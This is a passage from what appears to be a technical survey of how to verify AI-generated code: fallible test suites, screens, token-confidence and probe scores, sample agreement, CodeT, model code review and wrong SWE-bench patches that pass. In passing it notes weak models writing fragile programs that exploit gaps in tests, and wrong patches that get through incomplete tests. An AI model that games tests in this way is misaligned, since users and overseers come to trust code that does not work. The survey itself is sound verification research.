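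Models that were less accurate on a single attempt had a larger share of wrong programs among those accepted. The relationship was nearly linear across several families of models. Several of the weaker models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, no matter how many programs they generated.

Stroebl and colleagues' "false positive" figure is the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong, which rises as *p* falls even if *f* stays the same. The formula therefore predicts the pattern they found even without the explanation they suspected, which is that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests.

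Iyengar later computed *f* from the same collection of programs and found the opposite trend, with *f* higher for stronger models. Across 17 models, the original HumanEval tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar presents this as a replication but measured a different quantity, and the two findings are compatible. In an invented example, 88% of the accepted programs from a weak model with *p* = 0.1 and *f* = 0.015 would be correct, compared with 97% for a strong model with *p* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.31.

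The rise in *f* fits the shift towards silent errors in stronger models. *Variation in Verification* (2025) describes a similar pattern when language models judge other models' answers. Weak models contradict themselves, which reveals the error, while strong models carry an early mistake through a consistent argument. A measured *f* therefore applies only to a particular pairing of model and checker, and it must be measured again when the model changes.

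### Why the best number of attempts can be small

Accepting a wrong program can do more harm than having no program. Stroebl and colleagues therefore gave each accepted correct program a value of 1, subtracted a penalty for each accepted wrong one, and assigned a value of 0 if no program passed. They tried penalties of 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8, and treated computing as free. With a penalty of 4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. With a high enough penalty, it was best to make no attempts.

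Stopping after five free attempts makes sense only because tasks differ in *p*. The tasks still unsolved after several attempts are mostly hard, so a sixth attempt is less likely to be correct than the first. If every task had the same *p*, the two would be equally likely to be correct. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this variation in difficulty, with numbers taken from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In it, 58% of tasks are easy, with *p* = 0.87, and 42% are hard, with *p* = 0.13. The tests have *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.25.

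On the first attempt, about 84% of accepted programs are correct. The tests reject few first attempts at easy tasks and most first attempts at hard ones, so 83% of the tasks that go on to a second attempt are hard. Of the programs accepted on the second attempt, 58% are correct. On the third, 42% are, so with a penalty of 1, the user should stop after two attempts. For any one task, an accepted program is equally likely to be correct on every attempt, but across a mixed set of tasks, a program accepted later is less likely to be correct.

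The best number of attempts varied a good deal between models. Wrong acceptances rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B, but more gradually for the Code Llama and Command families, so many more attempts were worthwhile for those families when the penalty was low. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for the difference.

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the tasks are short, so these optima are weak evidence about current systems. The ceiling follows from arithmetic, and later work confirms it. Iyengar proved a version for a fixed number of draws and showed when the ceiling can be ignored. With *N* draws, a fallible checker lowers the success rate by at most *N* × *f* compared with one that never accepts a wrong program. If *f* is 0.001, the loss over ten draws is at most one percentage point.

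Checkers that give a score instead of a verdict are also an exception. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) derive the same two formulas in *ROC-n-reroll* and then let the user raise the score a program needs. A stricter threshold lowers both *t* and *f*. If *f* falls faster, accepted programs become more reliable, but finding one takes more draws. Reliability can keep rising to 100% or level off early, depending on whether any wrong answers get top scores. The user can't tell from the results of a few draws which will happen. A fixed test suite has no threshold to raise, though its owner can lower *f* by adding tests.

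### When a cheap screen pays

So far the checker has cost nothing. Exact checks can be expensive, and then it may be worth using a screen, a cheap and fallible check that decides which candidates go on to the exact one. (A screen might be a handful of tests or a model's score.)

Let *g* be the cost of generating a candidate, *a* the cost of screening it and *c* the cost of the exact check, which accepts all correct programs and no wrong ones. Without a screen, every candidate costs *g* + *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, so a correct program costs on average

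(*g* + *c*) / *p*.

Now add a screen that passes correct candidates with probability *t*₁ and wrong ones with probability *f*₁. Every candidate costs *g* + *a*, but only those that pass the screen incur the cost *c*. A candidate succeeds if it is correct and the screen passes it, which has probability *pt*₁. The average cost becomes

(*g* + *a* + *c*(*pt*₁ + (1 − *p*)*f*₁)) / (*pt*₁).

The screen pays if the second cost is lower than the first. Multiplying both by *pt*₁ and collecting terms gives

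*a* < *c*(1 − *p*)(*t*₁ − *f*₁) − *g*(1 − *t*₁).

Suppose generation takes no compute, one candidate in five is correct, the screen takes 1 unit of compute and the exact check takes 100. The screen passes 90% of correct candidates and 20% of wrong ones. Without the screen, finding a correct program takes an average of 100 / 0.2 = 500 units. With it, 34% of candidates go on to the exact check, so each candidate takes an average of 1 + 34 = 35 units. Each candidate has an 18% chance of being correct and passing the screen, so finding a correct program takes an average of 35 / 0.18, or about 194 units. The screen would save compute as long as it took less than 56 units per candidate.

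The last term in the inequality is the cost of replacing the correct programs that the screen rejects. When generation is expensive, as when an agent works for an hour on each candidate, this term can determine whether the screen is worth using. If *g* is 500 in the example, the screen lowers the total cost only if it costs less than 6, and if *g* is above 560, even a free screen raises the total cost. The factor 1 − *p* also means that a screen saves little when most candidates are correct. If generation is free, raising *p* to 0.9 lowers the screen's break-even cost from 56 to 7.

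A screen that removes very few programs must take very little time to run, or it will slow the whole process down. Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, tested several screens that filter programs before a neural network ranks them. Checking the syntax removed 1.3% of candidates on average, and a tool that looks for common coding errors removed 2.6%. On CodeContests, running the first ten tests removed 90% to 97%. This raised the speed of the smaller ranking network from 52 to 73 programs per second, while the error-finding tool lowered it to 48.

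These pipelines also lost accuracy, because they replaced the full test suite instead of running it on the programs that passed the screen. The best pipeline picked a correct program for 18.1% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 20.7% for the full suite, which handled only about three programs per second. Running an exact check after the screen avoids this loss, because the exact check still determines the final result.

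Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, worked out the best policy when the screen gives a score. A successful check saves the cost of a fresh search, so a candidate is worth checking exactly if its chance of passing, multiplied by the expected cost of that search, exceeds *c*. In the example, a fresh search costs 194, so the break-even chance is 100/194, or 51%. Candidates that pass the screen are correct 53% of the time, slightly above break-even, so they are worth checking. Those that fail are correct 3% of the time and should be discarded.

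Nobody knows these chances in advance for a new task. Dughmi and colleagues therefore designed a method that starts with a few candidates, checks the highest-scoring ones, and increases the number of candidates and checks until a candidate passes. It requires only that a higher score never mean a lower chance of passing. They tested it on 83 contest problems from LiveCodeBench, after removing those for which no candidate was correct, on which the search would never have ended. Counting an exact check as ten times the work of generating a candidate, the method found a correct program every time with less than a fifth of the work of the most efficient fixed plan that was equally reliable.

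### When the guesser and the checker share a mistake

All these formulas assume independent draws, fixed rates and one task at a time. The cost formulas also assume that every exact check takes the same time, although a test suite can stop early on a wrong program and a proof search may run until it times out.

Averaging *p* over tasks can make the search look much shorter than it is. Suppose that *p* is 0.9 on half the tasks and 0.1 on the other half, and that the checker is perfect. The search then takes an average of 5.6 draws per task, whereas the average *p* of 0.5 would suggest two. For some tasks *p* may be zero. Of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar counted 26 that none of 175 submitted systems had solved. If *p* is zero, a sound checker never accepts a program, so the search never ends, while a fallible checker eventually accepts a wrong one.

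Shared mistakes are more dangerous because they raise *f* on the tasks where the model goes wrong. For example, a model might write `largest` with `best = 0` because it assumes lists contain only positive numbers, then write tests under the same assumption. The model's tests may catch nine in ten wrong programs in general, but if all of its wrong versions of `largest` contain this error, *f* is 1 for this task. At *p* = 0.6, a program that passes the tests is then 60% likely to be correct, instead of 94%.

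He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Trap*, deliberately produced such mistakes by adding a misleading sentence to the descriptions of programming tasks without changing what counted as correct. The model that wrote the programs and the one that wrote the tests received the same description, and the tests then selected one of 64 candidate programs. With Qwen2.5-Coder 32B on HumanEval+, the share of tasks with a correct final choice fell from 85.8% to 72.0%, although at least one candidate was still correct for 84.0% of tasks. The share of tasks where a correct candidate existed but the tests selected a wrong one rose from 4.7% to 12.0%.

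The false assumption carried over into the tests. When the request included it, the share of tests with an input that contradicted it fell by 18.9 percentage points, whereas adding a true but irrelevant sentence made little difference. The models are small or old by current standards, and real requests rarely contain a falsehood so well suited to an experiment. But if one model writes both the program and its tests, misreading the request could have the same effect.

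Adding checkers helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Two independent checks with *f* = 0.1 have a combined *f* of 0.01, which at *p* = 0.1 raises the share of accepted programs that are correct from 53% to 92%. If both miss the same errors, the share stays at 53%. Iyengar studied eight language models that judged answers to competition mathematics questions, and found that at least six of them accepted a third of the wrong answers. Taking a majority of nine votes instead of one slightly raised the acceptance of wrong answers, from 50.7% to 53.4%. On a set of difficult science questions, the same change cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

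He and colleagues also kept the candidate programs written from instructions containing the false sentence, and removed that sentence only from the instructions for writing tests. Selecting programs with the new tests missed correct ones less often, even though the same model wrote the tests.

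## Fast estimates of whether a program is correct

When a program has no tests or specification, a quick check can estimate whether it is correct from the probabilities the model assigned to its own tokens, the model's internal activations, how well several attempts agree, or another model's reading of the code. These estimates usually take far less work than a proof, but because they all come from language models, they can repeat the mistakes that went into the program.

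### The model's own confidence

Averaging the probabilities a model assigns to a program's tokens gives a confidence score for the whole program with almost no extra computation. A user can also ask the model how likely its program is to be correct, which gives a *stated* confidence.

Confidence is *calibrated* if it matches how often the programs are correct. For example, 70% of the programs with a confidence of 70% should be correct. Calibration alone does not make a score useful. If a model solves 60% of its tasks and every program gets a confidence of 60%, the confidence is calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between programs.

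Researchers therefore also use the *Brier score*, which is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct program and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. If a share *b* of the programs is correct, reporting *b* every time gives a Brier score of *b*(1 − *b*), or 0.24 when *b* = 0.6. The *skill score* measures the improvement on this:

1 − Brier score / (*b*(1 − *b*)).

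A skill score of 0 means the estimates are no better than always reporting the average, and a score of 1 means they are perfect. Suppose *b* = 0.6 and a model reports 90% for half of its programs and 30% for the other half, and both figures are accurate. Its Brier score is 0.15 and its skill score is 0.375. A model that reports 95% for every program has a Brier score of about 0.36 and a skill score of −0.51.

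To rank programs, a score only has to put correct ones above wrong ones. *AUC* measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen correct program scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random scoring gives 0.5. *Expected calibration error*, another common measure, averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (Gros and Devanbu, 2025) explains that this error can be misleadingly low, because giving every program the same score, the overall fraction of programs that are correct, yields a perfect 0.

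Token probabilities are poor predictors of whether code is correct. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Rathnasuriya and Yang, 2026) computed 17 scores for four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The best score for each model had an AUC between 0.60 and 0.70 on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, and no score was consistently best. CodeLlama's average token probability on HumanEval+ was 0.962 in correct programs and 0.956 in wrong ones. In one example, a correct program that compared every pair of elements had nearly the same confidence as a wrong one that compared only neighbours.

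Keeping only the tenth of CodeLlama's MBPP+ programs with the highest confidence scores raised the share of correct ones from 46% to 66%. On BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks that rely heavily on libraries, the same rule kept no correct programs from either CodeLlama or QwenCoder, although the models solved 6.5% and 8.2% of the tasks, respectively.

Rescaling the scores does not help much. Rathnasuriya and Yang used Platt scaling, which fits a curve that converts a score into an estimated chance of being correct. It lowered the Brier score of CodeLlama's confidence on MBPP+ from 0.459 to 0.248, but the skill score was still only about 0.001, which means the rescaled confidence was barely more accurate than reporting the average every time.

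These results make sense because the probabilities describe the text of a program, not what it does when it runs. An unusual variable name lowers the model's confidence without changing the program's output. Training a model to follow instructions can also raise its confidence in wrong programs. For OpenCoder, average confidence rose from 0.87 to 0.92, with no clear improvement in telling wrong programs from correct ones.

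Stated confidence has been tested on much stronger models, though mainly outside programming. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 200 general questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models did worse than a calibrated form of random guessing, although more reasoning effort generally helped. For code, *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that far fewer than 80% of programs with a confidence of 80% or more were secure.

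A reviewer might only need to know which lines to look at first. To test how well estimates can identify those lines, Gros and Devanbu took GPT-4o programs that failed hidden tests, had stronger models find the smallest change that made each one pass, and counted the lines that had to change as wrong. In one function that rotates the digits of a number, the only error was a comparison sign. The table shows how well several estimates identified the wrong lines, including probes, which use a model's internal numbers, and agreement between samples.

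| Estimate for each line of GPT-4o's code | Skill score as given | Skill score after rescaling | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability in the line | −0.34 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Confidence the model states for the line | −0.18 | 0.17 | 0.75 |
| Agreement with other samples | −0.13 | 0.13 | 0.72 |
| Probe on a model with 0.5 billion parameters | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.76 |
| Probe on a model with 7 billion parameters | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

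A language model's stated confidence in each line of a program ranks the lines fairly well by how likely they are to be correct, but the percentages aren't reliable as probabilities until someone has rescaled them using programs whose errors are known.

### Reading the model's internal activity

While a model reads or writes text, each layer of its network computes a long list of numbers, called a *hidden state*, for every token. A *probe* is a simple formula that estimates something from these numbers, in this case whether the program is correct. Ribeiro and Devanbu (2025) built a probe in four steps in *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*.

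1. For many tasks, they took a correct program and one that failed its tests. They ran the model over each program together with the task description and recorded the hidden state at the last token in every layer.
2. They subtracted one hidden state in each pair from the other. For each layer, a standard statistical method, principal component analysis, then found the direction in which these differences varied most.
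3. They chose the layer whose direction best separated correct from wrong programs on tasks they had kept aside.
4. They scored each new program by how far its hidden state lies along that direction. If *h* is the hidden state and *v* the direction, the score is *h* · *v* / |*v*|, with the sign chosen so that correct programs tend to score higher.

The probe scores a program without running it or generating any text. In one task, the function had to add up the odd numbers at even positions in a list, and a wrong program looped over the odd positions instead. The probe ranked the correct program above the wrong one, whereas CodeLlama 7B assigned the wrong program a higher probability, and its stated confidence did not favour the correct one either.

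Using the best version of the probe to choose among HumanEval samples raised the success rate by an average of 21.3% relative to a single attempt. RankEF, a neural network trained to rank programs, raised it by 17.7%. On BigCodeBench, the probe raised it by 51.1%, but picking a sample at random raised it by 32.5%, so the probe accounts for well under half of the improvement.

In *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (August 2026) tested how much these results depend on how the probe is built. Given four candidates, one of them correct, the original probe had picked the correct one at best 41% to 63% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 25% by chance. They tried 576 combinations of model, benchmark, training data and design. The better way of computing the direction carried over between benchmarks,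 but the best prompt, the best place to read the hidden state and the best model did not.

A probe's direction may also partly reflect style rather than correctness, for example if the correct program in a training pair uses a one-line expression and the wrong one uses a loop. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore made new pairs by inserting one small fault into a correct program, such as changing a plus sign to a minus. On BigCodeBench, a probe trained on these pairs separated them very accurately, but this accuracy did not carry over to ranking candidates that models had written. The probe may have learned to recognise inserted faults, which could look quite different from a model's own mistakes.

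The probes that Gros and Devanbu trained also need training programs similar to the ones they are used on. They work on code from another model, so a probe on a small open model can be used to check GPT-4o's programs. But when the researchers trained the smaller probe on three sets of tasks and tested it on a fourth, it did much worse. On functions from real GitHub projects, the skill score for lines was 0.08 even after rescaling, and on HumanEval+ it was zero. All the networks in these probe experiments have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so larger ones may contain a clearer signal.

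### Agreement between several samples

If two programs for the same task give different outputs on the same input, at least one of them is wrong. Unlike differential testing against a reference program, this check doesn't require a trusted program. *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Valentin, Madadi and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a measure with a mathematical guarantee.

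They define a model's *error* on a task, *E*, as the chance that a randomly sampled program gives the wrong output on a randomly chosen input. Its *incoherence*, *I*, is the chance that two independently sampled programs give different outputs on such an input. Two programs can differ only if the first is wrong or the second is wrong. Each of these happens with probability *E*, so

*I* ≤ 2*E*.

If two samples disagree 30% of the time, the error must be at least 15%. We can estimate the incoherence, *I*, by running programs, without knowing any correct outputs. If 299 independent comparisons, each using two new programs and a new input, show no disagreement, we can be 95% confident that *I* is below 1%. To save money, Valentin and colleagues instead sampled a fixed set of programs for each task and reused it with many generated inputs.

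The tests covered 16 models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude 4 Opus. With ten programs per task, disagreement between them revealed 69% of the MBPP tasks on which a model made errors and 66% of the HumanEval tasks. Using 50 programs raised the detection rate by eight percentage points. Ranking the models by incoherence gave almost the same order as ranking them by their test results, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.94, so the method can compare models on tasks for which nobody has written a solution.

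The method has no false alarms when the task allows every input tested and each input has exactly one right output, because a task with no errors then can't produce a disagreement. If a task allows several right outputs, as with the Python sets whose order varied in SWE-bench Lite, two correct programs can disagree. They can also disagree on inputs that the task doesn't allow. The specification of `largest` doesn't cover an empty list, so one correct version may crash on it and another may return nothing.

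Low incoherence doesn't guarantee low error, because programs that make the same mistake agree with each other. Suppose that a fraction *q* of a model's programs for `largest` start with `best = 0`, that the rest are correct, and that a fraction *s* of the inputs contain only negative numbers. The error is *qs*. Two programs disagree only if exactly one of them has the mistake and the input contains only negative numbers, so the incoherence is 2*q*(1 − *q*)*s*. When half the programs have the mistake, the error and the incoherence are both 0.5*s*. When 90% have it, the error rises to 0.9*s* but the incoherence falls to 0.18*s*. When they all have it, the error is *s* and the incoherence is zero.

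Disagreement also doesn't show which program is wrong. CodeT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses agreement to choose a program. The model writes both the candidate programs and a set of tests, and CodeT runs every program on every test. It groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests and scores each group by multiplying the number of programs in it by the number of tests they pass. It then picks a program from the highest-scoring group.

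Suppose a model writes ten versions of `largest` and six tests, one of which expects the wrong answer. Four programs are correct and pass the other five tests, so their group scores 4 × 5 = 20. Three programs start with `best = 0` and also fail the one test that has only negative numbers, so their group scores 3 × 4 = 12. The last three crash and score 0. CodeT chooses a correct program even though one of the tests is wrong.

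Choosing the highest-scoring group can fail in three ways. If six programs had started with `best = 0`, their group would have scored 24 and beaten the correct group, even though the two groups give different test results. If no test had used a list of only negative numbers, the correct and faulty programs would have ended up in the same group. And if all ten programs had the mistake, there would have been no correct program to choose.

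Galanti, Susskind and Malach (2026), in *Fewer Bits, More Tries*, measured separately the losses from poor selection, uninformative tests and a lack of correct candidates. They compared CodeT with two ideal selectors. One always finds a correct program if there is one. The other makes the best possible choice from the test results, but can't distinguish programs that pass the same tests. With 500 candidates per task, poor selection lowered CodeT's score by 4.3 to 7.7 percentage points, depending on the benchmark, and uninformative tests lowered it by 5.4 to 18.6 points. On 57% of LiveCodeBench tasks, no candidate was correct, so better tests could not have helped.

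On BigCodeBench, the main problem was uninformative tests. A compressed Qwen2.5-Coder model with 7 billion parameters solved 46.3% of the tasks with one attempt. With 50 attempts, it solved 53.5% when Galanti and colleagues selected programs using the model's own tests, and 67.9% when they used some of the benchmark's tests instead. The gap was similar for Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, which solved 33.8% with eight attempts using its own tests and 53.9% using the benchmark's. It had produced usable tests for 96.2% of the tasks, so the problem was mostly what the tests checked.

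### A model that reads the code

Another way to estimate correctness is to give a model the code, usually with a description of what the code should do, and ask for a verdict or a list of suspected bugs. In the study by Rathnasuriya and Yang, a separate model that judged the programs without running them was hardly better than chance, with AUCs between 0.51 and 0.63. The strongest current models can do much better, especially when they are given the rule the code has to follow.

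The best evidence for this is a December 2026 study, Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026). A *logic bug* breaks a rule that the software is supposed to follow, often without causing a crash, much like a silent error. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, describes the set-up. The researchers collected 21 known bugs, mostly from the database SQLite and an image library, and gave the model the source code from before each repair. They tried four methods:

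- In *agentic code review*, the model reads the code, guesses where a rule might fail and tests its guesses.
- In an *informal correctness proof*, the model tries to argue in ordinary language that the code always follows the rule, and looks for the point where the argument breaks down.
- In *fuzzing*, a tool runs the program on huge numbers of generated inputs, with the model's help.
- In *symbolic execution*, a tool works out which inputs would lead the program down a particular path, with the model directing it.

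The model could submit up to 1,000 inputs in each of three runs. It had found the bug if any of them gave different results in the faulty and the repaired program. In the "blind" trials it had only the code, while in the "informed" trials the researchers also supplied the rule. These are the results for Claude Mythos 5:

| Method | Bugs found, blind | Bugs found, informed |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic code review | 11 of 21 | 20 of 21 |
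| Informal correctness proof | 8 of 21 | 21 of 21 |
| Fuzzing | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| Symbolic execution | 0 of 21 | 13 by reading the code, 2 of them confirmed by the tool |

Stating the rule nearly doubled the number of bugs that code review found. For this model, working out what the code should do was apparently harder than finding where it failed to do it. Results also varied widely between models. In blind code review, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one of the 21 bugs, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. All 21 bugs were public, so a model might have seen some in training, but the researchers also found previously unknown bugs in macOS, part of Linux and the Rust compiler.

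The study measures how many bugs a reviewer finds, but not how many false alarms it raises. It did not penalize the model for wrong guesses, and it identified the successful inputs using the repaired program, which a developer looking for an unknown bug does not have.

Fuzzing also looks worse here than it is in general, because it mostly detects crashes and other visible failures, which logic bugs rarely cause. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) compared a fuzzer with BigSleep, a bug finder based on a language model, on Chrome's JavaScript engine. Over six months, BigSleep found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, and the overlap was only 25%. In dedicated experiments it was about 60%, but each method still found many bugs that the other missed.

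Language models can raise many false alarms when they review programs. Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, repeatedly asked models to fix programs without telling them whether anything was wrong. The models consistently reported bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired faulty ones. They often got stuck adding and removing the same change indefinitely.

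If each pass repairs a share *r* of the faulty programs and breaks a share *d* of the correct ones, the share of correct programs, *p*, changes by (1 − *p*)*r* − *pd*. Since *d* was larger than *r*, a pass lowers *p* whenever at least half the programs are correct. With made-up rates of *r* = 20% and *d* = 30%, one pass would lower *p* from 60% to 50%.

A much better figure comes from Anthropic's search for vulnerabilities with Claude Mythos Preview, which produced 23,019 candidates in 281 open-source projects. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 90.8%. The reviewed candidates were probably not a random sample, so the rate for the rest may well be lower. Even if the rate were the same, the remaining 21,119 would include about 1,900 false alarms.

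A model that reviews its own programs may also show *self-preference*, rating them more highly than equally good programs by another model. To measure this, researchers have to show the same reviewer programs of equal quality from different models. Otherwise, they can't tell self-preference from a shared misunderstanding like the one in the experiments by He and colleagues. A related bias is that a model's programs might do better on inputs that the same model wrote. To guard against this, Valentin and colleagues generated their inputs from the benchmarks' own inputs.

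### Which estimates can rank or screen candidates

Average token confidence is a weak screen even where it works. Keeping the most confident tenth of CodeLlama's MBPP+ programs retains about 14% of the correct ones and 6% of the wrong ones. Because so many correct programs are lost, this screen is worthwhile only if generating a program takes less than about a twentieth of the compute needed to check it exactly. On BigCodeBench, it would discard every correct program. The adaptive search by Dughmi and colleagues could not rely on this score either, because it requires that a program's chance of passing the exact check never fall as its score rises.

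A team with plenty of tested programs of the same kind can train a probe on them to rank candidates, but it would have to retest the probe whenever the model or type of task changed. Agreement between samples needs no training data and is better suited to finding tasks that need attention. In the MBPP experiment, every task without errors passed the agreement check, as did 31% of tasks with errors. If 60% of tasks had no errors, about 83% of the tasks that passed would be free of errors. CodeT is a reasonable way to choose a program when no other tests exist, although on BigCodeBench the benchmark's own tests were far better.

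None of these estimates is sound, because a wrong program can have likely tokens, a favourable hidden state, and the same outputs as every other sample. A reviewing model's report is more useful if it includes an input that makes the program fail. For example, one run is enough to confirm a report that `largest` returns 0 for [-4, -2]. A report of no bugs provides no input to test, and the program may still be wrong.

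## Checking by running the program

Testing means running the program to find inputs on which it fails, using an oracle to judge each result. Methods differ mainly in how they choose the inputs and where they get the oracle.

### Four ways to test a program

In an *example test*, a person or a model writes down one input and the expected output:

```python
assert largest([5, 3, 7]) == 7
```

Python stops with an error if the condition after `assert` is false. In an example test, the oracle, or source of the correct answer, is the person who wrote the expected answer. Example tests are easy to read and quick to run, but each new input needs its own correct answer, so people usually write few tests, and these cover only the inputs their author thought of.

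*Property-based testing* replaces the expected output with a property that every output must have. A computer can then generate the inputs:

```python
import random

for _ in range(100):
    length = random.randint(1, 10)
    numbers = [random.choice([-1, 1]) * random.randint(1, 100)
               for _ in range(length)]
    result = largest(numbers)
    assert result in numbers
    assert all(x <= result for x in numbers)
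```

Each round of the loop creates a random list, runs the function and checks both conditions of the specification. When a check fails, most property-based testing tools *shrink* the input, simplifying it as long as the check still fails. A tool might reduce [-37, -4, -81] to [-1], which makes the mistake much easier to see.

Some properties catch a bug that others miss. The second assertion alone would never catch `best = 0`, because 0 is larger than every negative number. Checking that the order of the list makes no difference wouldn't catch it either, since the faulty function returns 0 for both [-4, -2] and [-2, -4]. Checking that adding 1 to every number raises the result by 1 would catch it, because the faulty function returns 0 for both [-4, -2] and [-3, -1]. This last check compares two runs of the same program, so nobody has to know the right answer to either. For complicated programs,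 people can often write only partial properties like these. For example, `merge_bookings` must keep every booked hour booked, which the faulty version fails to do.

*Fuzzing* looks for inputs that make a program crash or hang. A typical fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as small image files. It copies one, changes some bytes at random, runs the program on the result and records which parts of the code ran. If the changed file reached new code, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further. Suppose an image reader checks the first four bytes of a file one after another. A random file would pass all four checks about once in 4.3 billion tries. A fuzzer that changes one of these bytes at a time and keeps each partial success needs only a few thousand tries.

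The oracle in fuzzing is the crash itself, so the fuzzer needs no information about the program's purpose. Developers often add *sanitizers*, which are extra checks that stop the program as soon as it does something like reading memory it shouldn't. A fuzzer would find nothing wrong with `largest`, which returns a number for every non-empty list. But if a developer puts the two assertions at the end of the function, a wrong answer becomes a crash that a fuzzer can find. (The same assertions can also become the statement in a proof, which would then cover every input.)

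*Differential testing* runs two programs on the same inputs and compares their outputs, so the second program is the oracle. For `largest`, this could be Python's `max`. The method is well suited to checking a rewrite of a working program. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes a task from the benchmark Terminal-Bench 4.0 in which an agent must replace part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks, with code that is at least 5,000 times faster. A hidden checker runs both versions on many kinds of network, including empty ones, and compares the results. If NetworkX has a bug, the replacement has to reproduce it wherever the tests trigger it.

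*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) points out that an existing program also settles many questions that a written specification leaves open. But comparing a new version with the existing program covers only the inputs that someone tries. In the paper's example, if no test stores a 4-megabyte value, nobody knows whether the new version can store one.

### How the choice of inputs affects what tests find

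The faulty `largest` fails only when every number in the list is negative. Suppose that each number is negative half the time. A list of ten numbers then exposes the bug with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If a share *s* of generated inputs expose a bug, the chance that *k* independent tests find it is

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

For *s* = 1/1,024 and *k* = 100, the probability of finding the bug is about 9%. A tester would need about 4,700 lists to raise it to 99%.

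Now suppose that the generator picks each length from 1 to 10 equally often, as in the code above. The share of lists that expose the bug is

(1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/1,024) / 10 ≈ 0.1.

About one test in ten now finds the bug, so 44 tests give a 99% chance of finding it. With 100 tests, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 37,000. The function and its specification haven't changed, but each test is about a hundred times more likely to expose the error. Half of that increase comes from lists with a single number.

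Short lists work well here because the bug appears only when every element meets a condition, which is more likely when there are few elements. Other bugs appear only on long lists, and this generator would never find them. A good generator therefore mixes sizes and includes unusual values, such as zeros, duplicates and the largest number the program can handle. More tests don't help if the generator can't produce an input that triggers the bug. For example, the `get_positive` function, which turned 2.7 into 2, would pass any number of tests that contain only whole numbers.

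For the same reason, a failure rate measured on generated inputs may not apply to real ones. The faulty `largest` fails on fewer than one in 1,000 random lists of ten numbers, but it may fail every time on lists of Arctic temperatures in January.

### Wrong patches that pass

The best measurements of how often wrong programs pass their tests come from the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. Each problem comes with example tests that the project's developers wrote when they fixed it.

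Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that the benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed in their fix. They took passing patches from three coding tools and ran all of each project's test files on them. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed.

They then used differential testing to look for errors that the developers' tests didn't cover. Their tool, PatchDiff, gives a language model the generated patch and the developers' own patch, and prompts it to write tests that pass with one and fail with the other. It found different behaviour in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't necessarily an error, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% of them certainly incorrect. From this, they estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

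One of the wrong patches was for SymPy, a library for algebra. When automatic evaluation was off, creating an ordinary point failed with an error that imaginary coordinates were not allowed. The generated patch skipped the check for imaginary coordinates whenever evaluation was off. This removed the false error, but it also made the library accept points with imaginary coordinates.

Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, used stronger tests and found a higher share of wrong patches. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard in December 2025. GPT-5, given the developers' fix for each problem, wrote additional tests. These tests rejected 2,184 of the patches, or 19.8%. The leading agent dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

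In one problem, the web framework Django had to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can only hold text. The developers' fix converts the password to text first, but the original test used the password "secret", which is already text. Twenty-five patches left out the conversion and passed the test, even though they fail if the password in the settings is a number.

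The accuracy of the 19.8% figure depends on how fair the new tests are. Yu and colleagues inspected them, found 53 problems where the tests required details specific to the developers' fix, and corrected those tests by hand. Leaving out these problems lowers the number of rejected patches to 1,683, or 15.2% of the total. They also examined 100 rejected patches and attributed 47 to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes. Some of these cases are debatable. For example, one Django patch fails on numeric passwords, and not everyone would call it wrong for that reason. Even so, probably at least one in ten passing patches in these studies was wrong, and possibly as many as one in five.

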